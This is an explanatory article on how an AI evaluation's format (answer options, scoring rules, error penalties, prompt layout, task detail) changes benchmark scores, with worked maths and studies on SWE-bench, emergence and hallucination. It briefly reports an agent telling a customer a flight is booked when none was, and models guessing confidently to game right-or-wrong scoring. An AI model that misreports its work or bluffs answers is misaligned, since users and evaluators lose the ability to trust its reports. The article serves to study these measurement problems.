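# How evaluation format changes which AI capabilities are measured

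## What a test score says about an AI system

Evaluating an AI system means giving it tasks and grading what it produces. Developers use evaluations to decide which version to release, buyers to choose between products, and regulators to judge which systems need closer monitoring. Most systems tested today are large language models, which respond to text with text, or agents, which are language models with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The public usually sees the result as a single percentage on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that lets people compare systems.

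A system's test score depends on both the system and the evaluation format, which is everything about the test except the system and the underlying problem. The format includes the wording of the task, the number of messages and attempts, the tools, the budget and the grading. Changing any of these can change the score even when the system stays the same.

### The parts of an evaluation

A task is one problem with a criterion for success, and its wording can reveal more or less of what the grader will look for. In a single-turn test, the system gets one message and gives one answer, while in a multi-turn test the information arrives over several messages. Paying people to type those messages is expensive, so testers often use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a budget during the test. Anthropic,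 the developer of the Claude models, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and its harness together.

The grader decides whether an answer counts as correct. It can be an answer key, a set of software tests, another model or a human expert. Graders can also differ in what they check. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends a session by telling the customer that the flight is booked, while the database holds no reservation. This agent would pass if the grader read only the conversation, but fail if the grader checked the database.

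Last comes the average. Write m for the model, f for the format and x₁ to xₙ for the tasks. The score is then

S(m, f) = (1/n) × [g_f(m, x₁) + g_f(m, x₂) + … + g_f(m, xₙ)]

where g_f(m, x) is the grade that format f gives to m's answer to task x. In the simplest case the grade is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the format allows several attempts, g_f also needs a rule for combining them, such as taking the best one.

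Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, but writes 30 of those answers as full sentences when the answer key contains only a number. A human grader would give it 80%, while a program that requires an exact match with the key would give it 50%. The human grader's score is 30 percentage points higher, or 60% higher in relative terms.

A leaderboard holds the format f fixed and compares S(m₁, f) with S(m₂, f). The order of the two models may change under another format, because one of them may be much better at writing bare numbers. To find out what the format contributes, an experimenter has to keep the model fixed and change one part of f at a time.

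A score also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Its example is a benchmark that borrows questions from a no-calculator mathematics exam. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is a poor guide to how well the model handles harder numbers.

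### Performance and capability

A score records a system's performance on a particular occasion, but readers mostly want to know about its capability, meaning what it could do under stated conditions. Cognitive scientists have used a similar distinction, between performance and competence, since Noam Chomsky drew it in 1965. A system can perform well without the competence a test is meant to measure, or perform poorly despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. The paper argues that people who study language models worry almost exclusively about the first case, discounting successes but accepting failures as evidence that a model lacks the competence.

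*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a language model, like an anxious student, may do worse on a test than its abilities warrant. A false-belief test checks whether the test-taker understands that other people can believe things that are untrue. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, may fail to answer in the required form and yet assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones.

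What, then, would it mean for the model to have the ability? The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they leave open whether a model is an agent at all. More useful for reading scores is where they draw the model's boundary. They identify a language model with the core function that takes in a list of text fragments and gives every possible next fragment a score. The rule for choosing among the fragments, the hidden instructions that a company inserts before the user's first message and the content filters all count as background conditions. (They allow that a piece of scaffolding that stays the same in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model.)

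On this account, a capability claim is incomplete unless it states the test conditions. For example, "The model can fix software faults" cannot be checked until it is restated as something like "Given a written report, the full code, a command line and one attempt, the model fixes 60 of these 100 faults."

Test conditions also include elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a system's best performance through prompts, tools, attempts and budget. NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers who do too little elicitation miss abilities the model has. It also warns that too much tuning on the test's own questions produces a prompt that suits little else. As a rule of thumb, the network recommends holding back 20–30% of the questions until the final run.

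Because a test's format affects the score, failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than it seems. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which studies how larger computing budgets affect scores, used one simple harness throughout, so it presents its results as a conservative lower bound. Format also complicates fair comparison. NAAIMES calls for identical grading for every model but allows different prompts when the aim is to learn the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about it.

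A system can also get the right answers without having the ability a test is meant to measure. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model that identified collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the drain. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, performance fell by more than 20%.

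Researchers disagree about how much evidence it takes to rule this out. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three standards from the philosophy of psychology. For a test of "reasoning" made of number sequences, such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, where the next number is 21, a causal standard requires that reasoning exist inside the model and produce the scores. An inferential standard requires only that the evidence support the way people use the scores. Freiesleben prefers an older standard, from 1955, which defines "reasoning" by its relations to other abilities. If the sequence test measures reasoning, its scores should rise and fall with scores on logic puzzles and planning, and relate to memory as theory predicts. This standard is demanding, but researchers can meet it because running another hundred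 tests is far easier on a language model than on a person. Its main weakness is that the theory comes from human psychology, and Freiesleben concedes that the relations between abilities may be different in machines.

### One software fault in five formats

Suppose a small web server has a single fault. It crashes when a client sends empty input, because the code tries to read a first character that isn't there. A tester could turn this fault into at least five different tests.

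In a multiple-choice question, the system sees twenty lines of code and four possible explanations for a crash, and picks one. It needs to recognise a fault that someone has already traced to those twenty lines. It writes no code, and random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

**Detailed issue report with hidden tests.** The system gets the whole codebase and an issue report. The report includes the request that crashes the server, the error message and the desired behaviour, which is to reply with error code 400 ("bad request") and keep running. A program then runs tests that the system had no access to. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark built from real software projects, works roughly this way. The system has to find the right place in a large body of code and repair it without breaking anything else. The task is fully specified because the statement contains all the information needed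 to produce an answer that the grader accepts. If the report also named the faulty line, the task would be overspecified, because the report would give away part of the work the test is meant to measure.

Suppose the system gets the codebase and a one-line request, "the server crashes on empty input". The request doesn't say whether a message made only of spaces counts as empty, or whether the server should reject the input or send back a blank page. The task is underspecified, meaning that its statement leaves out requirements the grader will use to judge the answer. The system has to reproduce the crash, look at how the project handles similar cases and make a sensible choice. If the hidden tests require error code 400, a system that sends a blank page fails, even though many users would have been content with that.

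In the conversation format, the user begins with "the server keeps going down". Several messages later, the user says that the crashes happen when the phone app sends an empty form, and later still that old versions of the app cannot handle error codes. The system needs to ask good questions, remember what the user has said, and drop an early guess when a new fact contradicts it.

**A change that a maintainer must accept.** Even if a repair stops the crash, the maintainer (the person responsible for the project) may object that it has no test of its own, ignores the project's conventions, or rewrites forty lines where two would do. This version requires judgement about a particular codebase, including preferences that nobody has written down.

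The five versions can't be ranked from easiest to hardest because they test different abilities. In a conversation, the system can ask about a detail it would have to guess from the one-line request. A system that easily repairs the server could still fail the multiple-choice version by writing a paragraph instead of a letter. Yet a benchmark built from any of the five could be labeled "debugging". Testers can also combine formats. For a similar fault, a login that accepts an empty password, Anthropic sketches an evaluation that combines tests, automatic checks of the code, and a second model that grades the code's quality.

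### Why the automatic single-turn test became the norm

Benchmarks began as a way for computer buyers in the 1960s to compare machines by running the same program on each. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the modern form to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s. IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA promoted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which competitors used public training data and a neutral referee scored their entries. The framework was partly a response to critics who had accused the field of preferring glamorous theories to working systems. It also let researchers who used to get results twice a year check an idea every hour.

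The main arguments for single-message benchmarks are still their low cost, their repeatability and the comparability of their results. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards institute NIST recommends automated benchmarks especially to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. Single-message tests make models easier to compare because every model receives exactly the same input. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so different models soon receive different inputs.

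Fully specifying a task makes its score more reliable but narrows what the score measures. Anthropic's guide says that a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and that the description should make clear everything the grader checks. It describes a benchmark task that asked for a script without naming the file to put it in, although the tests looked for one particular file. A capable agent could fail that task, so a test writer is right to specify the file name. But people who ask for software often leave out file names, and the corrected task no longer tests whether an agent can handle that part of the job.

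NAAIMES sees the same pressure at work in automatic grading, which pulls test makers towards abilities that a machine can score.

### From narrow tests to general claims

Raji and colleagues object to how researchers extended shared tests, not to shared tests themselves. The Common Task Framework began with narrow tasks such as transcribing speech, where one could ask whether the test resembled the task. Researchers later applied the same method to "visual understanding" and "language understanding", and treated finite datasets as measures of general ability. The paper's title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world.

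People have made claims about benchmark scores that go well beyond what the benchmarks cover. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English language tasks, grew out of 30 proposals that its makers gathered in an informal survey of colleagues. They then dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward file formats. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, took its categories from a dictionary database built for another purpose, and 45% of its images came from the United States, against about 1% each from China and India. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft called a model's above-human score on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

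Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks to a general benchmark would not fix it. They want benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions. Their argument is persuasive against treating a dataset as the definition of an ability, but it has less force against the modest claim that a score on one test helps predict scores on others, which is an empirical matter. In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) agrees that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. But Kearns also estimates underlying capabilities from a large public leaderboard, and these estimates predict results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than model size does. Scores therefore carry some information beyond their own tasks, though how far it extends has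 to be measured case by case.

Complaints about benchmarks have multiplied since. Eriksson and colleagues collected about 110 critical publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and sorted the criticism into nine overlapping groups:

- careless collection and documentation of data
- weak construct validity
- neglect of the social setting in which people will use a system
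- narrow scope
- commercial and competitive pressure
- gaming, including the problem known as Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure
- benchmarks that become standard through citation rather than merit
- saturation, when the best systems all score near the top
- risks that nobody has thought to test for

Several of these concern format directly. Under narrow scope, the review criticises "one-time testing logic", which treats a single run on a static test, with no people involved, as a measure of what a model can do. Under gaming, it lists contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. In one case from 2023, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems that a contest website had posted before 5 September 2021, but none of those posted later.

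A review like this shows which complaints recur but not how common the faults are, because Eriksson and colleagues started from the paper by Raji and her co-authors, followed citations outwards and kept only publications whose main purpose was criticism. Bean and colleagues come closer to measuring how common the faults are, because they started from papers that introduced benchmarks at six leading conferences. Their reviewers agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the overall pattern is clear. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was claimed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against a stored answer was used to score 81.3% of benchmarks and was the only scoring method for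 40.7%.

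## Answer formats and scoring rules

A program can check an answer against a stored key only if the answer has a predictable form. Multiple choice guarantees this because every valid answer is a letter. Frederick J. Kelly introduced the format in 1916 as a quick alternative to marking essays, and later warned that tests built on it reduce learning to finding shortcuts. A language model can also gain marks without knowing the answer, by guessing correctly or using clues in the options.

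### Multiple choice and free answers

Take a model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a four-option test and picks at random on the rest. It guesses right on a quarter of the remaining 40%, which adds 10 percentage points, so it scores about 70%. In general, a model that knows a share k of the answers, on a test with n options per question, has an average score of

s = k + (1 − k)/n

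Guessing narrows the gap between models' scores. If models guess at random among four options when they don't know the answer, one that knows 60% of the answers scores 70% and one that knows 40% scores 55%, so a 20-point difference in knowledge becomes a 15-point difference in score. With ten options, they would score 64% and 46%, a gap of 18 points. A tester could use the same assumption to estimate a model's knowledge from its score, but real models rarely guess blindly. For example, a model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time.

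The options can also give away the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items excluded from its training.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% |
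| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (an expanded set of expert-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the additional wrong ones. A model trained to answer from the options alone did slightly better on it than on MMLU, although having more options should make guessing harder. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by a language model are easier to tell apart from the right one. In the first version of TruthfulQA, test-takers could often find the answer by picking the odd one out of four options. The revised version has only two options to prevent this, but a model trained to answer from the options alone still reached 83%.

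Published scores aren't necessarily inflated by these amounts. Chandak and colleagues trained their model specifically to exploit the options. When they instead prompted the same model with just the options, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. A model that can also see the question may well solve it without exploiting the options.

Chandak and colleagues compared the formats more directly by giving Qwen2.5-7B the same problems with and without answer options. They used the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems whose answers are numbers or formulas, so a rule-based program can reliably check free answers. The model got about 52% of the problems right without options and scored well above that with them. Agreement between the two formats on which problems the model got right was only 0.26 on Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In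 85% of the mismatches, the model picked the right option for a problem it got wrong without options.

They also showed the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. This lowered the score to about 50%, almost the same as for free answers, but π rose only to 0.43. The average was nearly right even though the method often gave the wrong result on individual problems.

Free answers in ordinary language are harder to grade because there are many ways to phrase a correct answer. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model compares the free answer with a stored correct one. On MATH, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) reached a π of 0.97. The far larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 when given the stored answer, but 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without it.

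The researchers then hand-graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The best matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, switching from multiple choice to free answers cut scores by over 20%, and the best models in the comparison reached 60%. The rankings also changed. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Someone who uses a multiple-choice leaderboard to choose a model for writing answers could therefore pick the wrong one.

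Cost is no longer a strong reason to use multiple choice. Across 17 models, collecting free-form answers and matching them to a reference answer cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options. They typically solved the problem first and then, if their answer wasn't listed, tried again or went through the options one by one.

Answer matching has limits. Many questions make no sense without their options ("Which of these is true?"), and dropping unsuitable questions removed more than half of the two datasets and left a larger share of science and mathematics. The method also needs questions with a single correct answer, which excludes tasks such as translation and most programming. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for instance by giving several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice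 results, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching.

Multiple choice has since become less common in tests of the strongest models. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists nine evaluations in the November 2026 version of the firm's main index, none of them multiple choice. The firm still uses the format in its separate tests of other languages and of questions about images.

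### All-or-nothing scoring and sudden abilities

Grading a long answer as either right or wrong can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. This mattered for AI safety because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

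In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the apparent leaps in ability as models grow came mainly from the scoring. If a task has 20 independent steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and passing requires all 20, the chance of passing is p²⁰, which can rise sharply even when p improves steadily.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of 20 | Chance of getting all 20 right |
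|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

From the third row to the last, the average number of steps the model gets right rises by less than two, but its all-or-nothing score rises by 70 percentage points.

For a language model, the steps are tokens, the short pieces of text that it produces one at a time. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues write the loss of a model with N parameters as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the probability of getting L tokens right is roughly

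accuracy(N) ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

In the last step, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that errors on different tokens are independent. They admit that this isn't true, but the resulting curves still resemble the published jumps in performance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring rule can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, using arithmetic problems and four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When an answer of four or five digits had to be entirely correct, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When the same outputs were graded by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly. A short test cannot distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero, so the paper also added more questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Sparse data on large models can add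 to the impression of a leap, and this test included no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

The pattern extended beyond arithmetic. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. For LaMDA, a Google model family, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which gives graded credit based on the probability the model assigns to each option, and the sudden jumps in performance disappeared. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

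Some tasks do require every step to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. For such tasks, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, and its sharp rise reflects a real change in usefulness. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute also depends on what counts as mastering a task. Schaeffer and colleagues can accept this, because their argument concerns what happens inside the model as it grows. If someone measures the per-step accuracy p as the model grows, even a steep rise in p²⁰, the chance of getting 20 steps right, need not be surprising.

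Later work found jumps that smoother scoring did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, during training, using accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. On all three measures, performance began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists tasks that still show jumps, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also questions the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below the cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump.

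*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined the role of chance in training by comparing models of the same design trained from different random starting points. On an addition task, the results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remained under a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. One bad token still determines that score, but the score has no pass mark that could create the split by itself.

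A jump in an all-or-nothing score is therefore poor evidence of a jump in the underlying ability, as the 2023 argument holds. That doesn't mean abilities always grow smoothly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the matter as contested in October 2026.

### Credit for "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading encourages such plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations.

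Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. A model that says "I don't know" when unsure will therefore score lower on average than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

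The remedy is to make errors cost something. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model trained to maximize its score should answer only when its confidence exceeds t and otherwise abstain. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With the 90% threshold, a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering. Some school exams have long used the same principle. On a four-option test, deducting a third of a point for each error sets t at 25%, so a blind guess scores zero on average.

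Kalai and colleagues want test makers to state the threshold in the instructions. Otherwise a cautious model and a bold one may differ only in the error penalty they assume, and no single ranking can be fair to both. They also want mainstream benchmarks, including SWE-bench, to penalize errors, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while dozens of better-known tests reward guessing.

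The derivation is sound, but it shows only that the incentive exists, not how much of the problem it causes. Kalai and colleagues trace some hallucinations to the first stage of training, before any benchmark is used. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model that has completed only that stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A single penalty also treats every error as equally bad, although a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong birthday.

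Work on training supports the argument about incentives. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report that rewarding models only for right answers often makes their confidence less accurate and increases wrong answers in other subjects. They had models state a confidence with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward. The Brier penalty for each answer is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, so a wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. Training this way made both the answers and the stated confidence more accurate.

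### How often models guess on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a prominent benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, already penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Models get no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or unanswered. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer and a confidence threshold of 50% for answering.

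The penalty changed the ranking from the start. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the most correct answers, 39% each, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall with 36% correct and a score of 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

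hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + unanswered)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or left unanswered, so it is not the share of the model's answers that were wrong. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 9 wrong and leaves 1 unanswered has a hallucination rate of 90%. A model that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and leaves 45 unanswered has a rate of 50%, even though it made five times as many errors. The figure is best read as a guessing rate, though some wrong answers presumably come from firm false beliefs, which can't be distinguished from guesses on this test.

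In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm revised the benchmark in October, removing questions that had become too easy. The new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Because the questions changed, the September and later figures are only roughly comparable, but that change alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

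A low hallucination rate is weak evidence that a model knows much. In September, before the revision, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can also know a great deal and still often guess when it doesn't know the answer. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview took first place in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that the model's lead was much larger in accuracy than in the main score, because its hallucination rate was 88%.

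In the autumn 2026 results, the ranking of two models depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a main score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a main score of 54 and an 11% hallucination rate, which implies about 59% correct and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 would lead by 9 points under right-or-wrong grading, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 8 when each error loses 1 point. The two would tie at a penalty of about half a point, which suits a user who wants an answer whenever the model is at least one-third sure.

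Artificial Analysis uses another rule when it adds the benchmark to its overall index. Accuracy contributes up to 10 points out of 100, and the share of missed questions on which the model did not give a wrong answer contributes up to 5. A model that refused everything would score 5 points, as would one that answered everything and got half of it right. The penalty for a wrong answer also grows with accuracy, because the second part is calculated only over missed questions. For a model that gets 60% right and abstains on the rest, a first wrong answer subtracts 1.25 times as many points as another correct answer would add. At 90% right, it subtracts five times as many.

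### Wording and layout

Even when the question, the answer format and the scoring rule stay the same, the layout of the prompt can affect the result, such as whether a colon or a dash follows the word "Question", or whether the labels are in capitals. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) measured this effect on several open models, using prompts that contained a few worked examples. With LLaMA-2-13B, the difference in accuracy between layouts reached 76 percentage points. Layout still affected results when the models were larger, the prompts contained more examples, or the models had been trained to follow instructions.

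That figure is a maximum from tests of 2023 models. Both the models and the way people test them have changed since then, so it is a poor estimate of the effect in 2026. Artificial Analysis, for example, now gives models plain instructions with no worked examples, which removes one part of the prompt whose layout could affect scores. Its graders also accept valid variations in how a model writes its answer.

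The 2023 paper also found that a layout that suited one model often did not suit another, which supports NAAIMES's argument for letting prompts differ between models. The 2023 paper proposes a different remedy called FormatSpread, a program that tries a sample of reasonable layouts and reports the range of scores. If one model ranges from 55% to 75% and another from 60% to 70%, a test with a single layout could rank either one first.

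## How much the task statement tells the system

Prompts also differ in how much detail they include about the task. Researchers have studied this most closely in programming, where they can shorten or lengthen a request and still run the same tests on the resulting code. Most of this work uses SWE-bench or its successors.

### How SWE-bench works

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real change to an open-source project. Users of these projects report faults and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer proposes a code change, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve it. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), the benchmark's builders collected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file, then kept those with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after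 it. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that this produced 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe what happens when a system attempts a task:

1. The system receives the project's code as it stood before the change, and the text of the issue.
2. It explores the code, edits it and submits a patch, which is a list of changed lines.
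3. A program applies the patch and runs the new tests from the original pull request, which the system never sees. These failed before the change and should now pass.
4. The program also runs older tests, to check that the patch has not broken anything else. The system solves the task only if every test passes.

The user wrote the issue for maintainers, who could ask questions, and the programmer wrote the tests to check one particular change. So a system may solve the problem in the issue and still fail the tests.

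In 2024 OpenAI tried to weed out such tasks. It had 93 professional developers check the issues and tests, then released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed. For SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 1,865 tasks (731 of them public), Scale AI had people rewrite each problem statement and add a list of requirements (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). An "interface" field names any new functions or classes the tests require.

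### Three kinds of missing information

Suppose the user tells the system only that the web server from the earlier example crashes on empty input. The system can infer some of the missing details from context. If the rest of the code answers bad requests with error code 400, the repair should probably do the same. Only the user knows other details, such as whether old versions of the phone app can handle error codes, so the system has to ask. But a hidden test might also require the error message to read "Body must not be blank", even though a dozen other wordings would do and the system could not have learned the required one from the code or the user.

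A test can reasonably leave out details that the system could infer or ask about, since inferring and asking are useful abilities. But a test is defective if it requires an arbitrary detail that the task statement omits, because passing then takes luck or recalling the original solution from the training data.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. A date-selection form in Django, a toolkit for building websites, crashes when someone submits an enormous year, month or day. The only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash, but the hidden test requires the code to return the text "0-0-0". A system that instead returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

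Whether it is fair to leave a detail out of the task statement depends partly on the format. In a single-turn test, the system can't ask questions, so it can't find out a detail that only the user knows any more than it can an arbitrary one.

### What real requests leave out

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared benchmark issues with what developers type to coding agents. From a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and agents, they took the first request in each session and kept the 718 that asked for programming work. A language model sorted the content of these requests, and of 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, into categories. For a bug, the categories were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce it, the software environment and additional information. For a new feature, they were the request itself,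 the motivation and additional information.

In 88% of the real requests, developers stated only the problem and, at most, some extra information such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark problems were that sparse. The real requests were also mostly casual, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal. The difference in length was smaller, with real requests averaging 1,427 characters and four coding benchmarks averaging 1,672 to 2,776.

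Kim and colleagues then rewrote benchmark tasks to match the real sessions. They selected problems that contained every category of information, so that they could remove one category at a time. This gave them 192 bugs and 189 feature requests. The rewritten tasks kept the same code, original solution and hidden tests. In the main experiment, about three-quarters of the 381 requests contained only the problem statement and the rest included more information, as in the real sessions. Seven models attempted each task three times in the same simple harness.

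| Model | Solved, original statement | Solved, realistic request | Change for bugs (points) | Change for features (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 | −0.5 |
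| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model did worse with the realistic requests, with scores falling by an average of 6.4 percentage points, or about 14% of the original score. Six of the seven models also cost more per task, which suggests that they searched the code for information the request left out.

The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second and passing Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. The change in ranking is weaker evidence than the overall fall, because the two models finished only half a point apart. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between them, but the averages in their table imply only 1.5.

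To find out which information mattered, Kim and colleagues removed one category at a time and tested four of the models. Rewriting a request in a casual style without removing any information made no significant difference. For bugs, removing the additional information, the environment and the reproduction steps together lowered scores by only 1.8 points on average. Then removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points, with a significant fall for all four models. For features, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the fall was significant for only one individual model. They suggest that a feature request already includes what the user wants, which leaves less to add.

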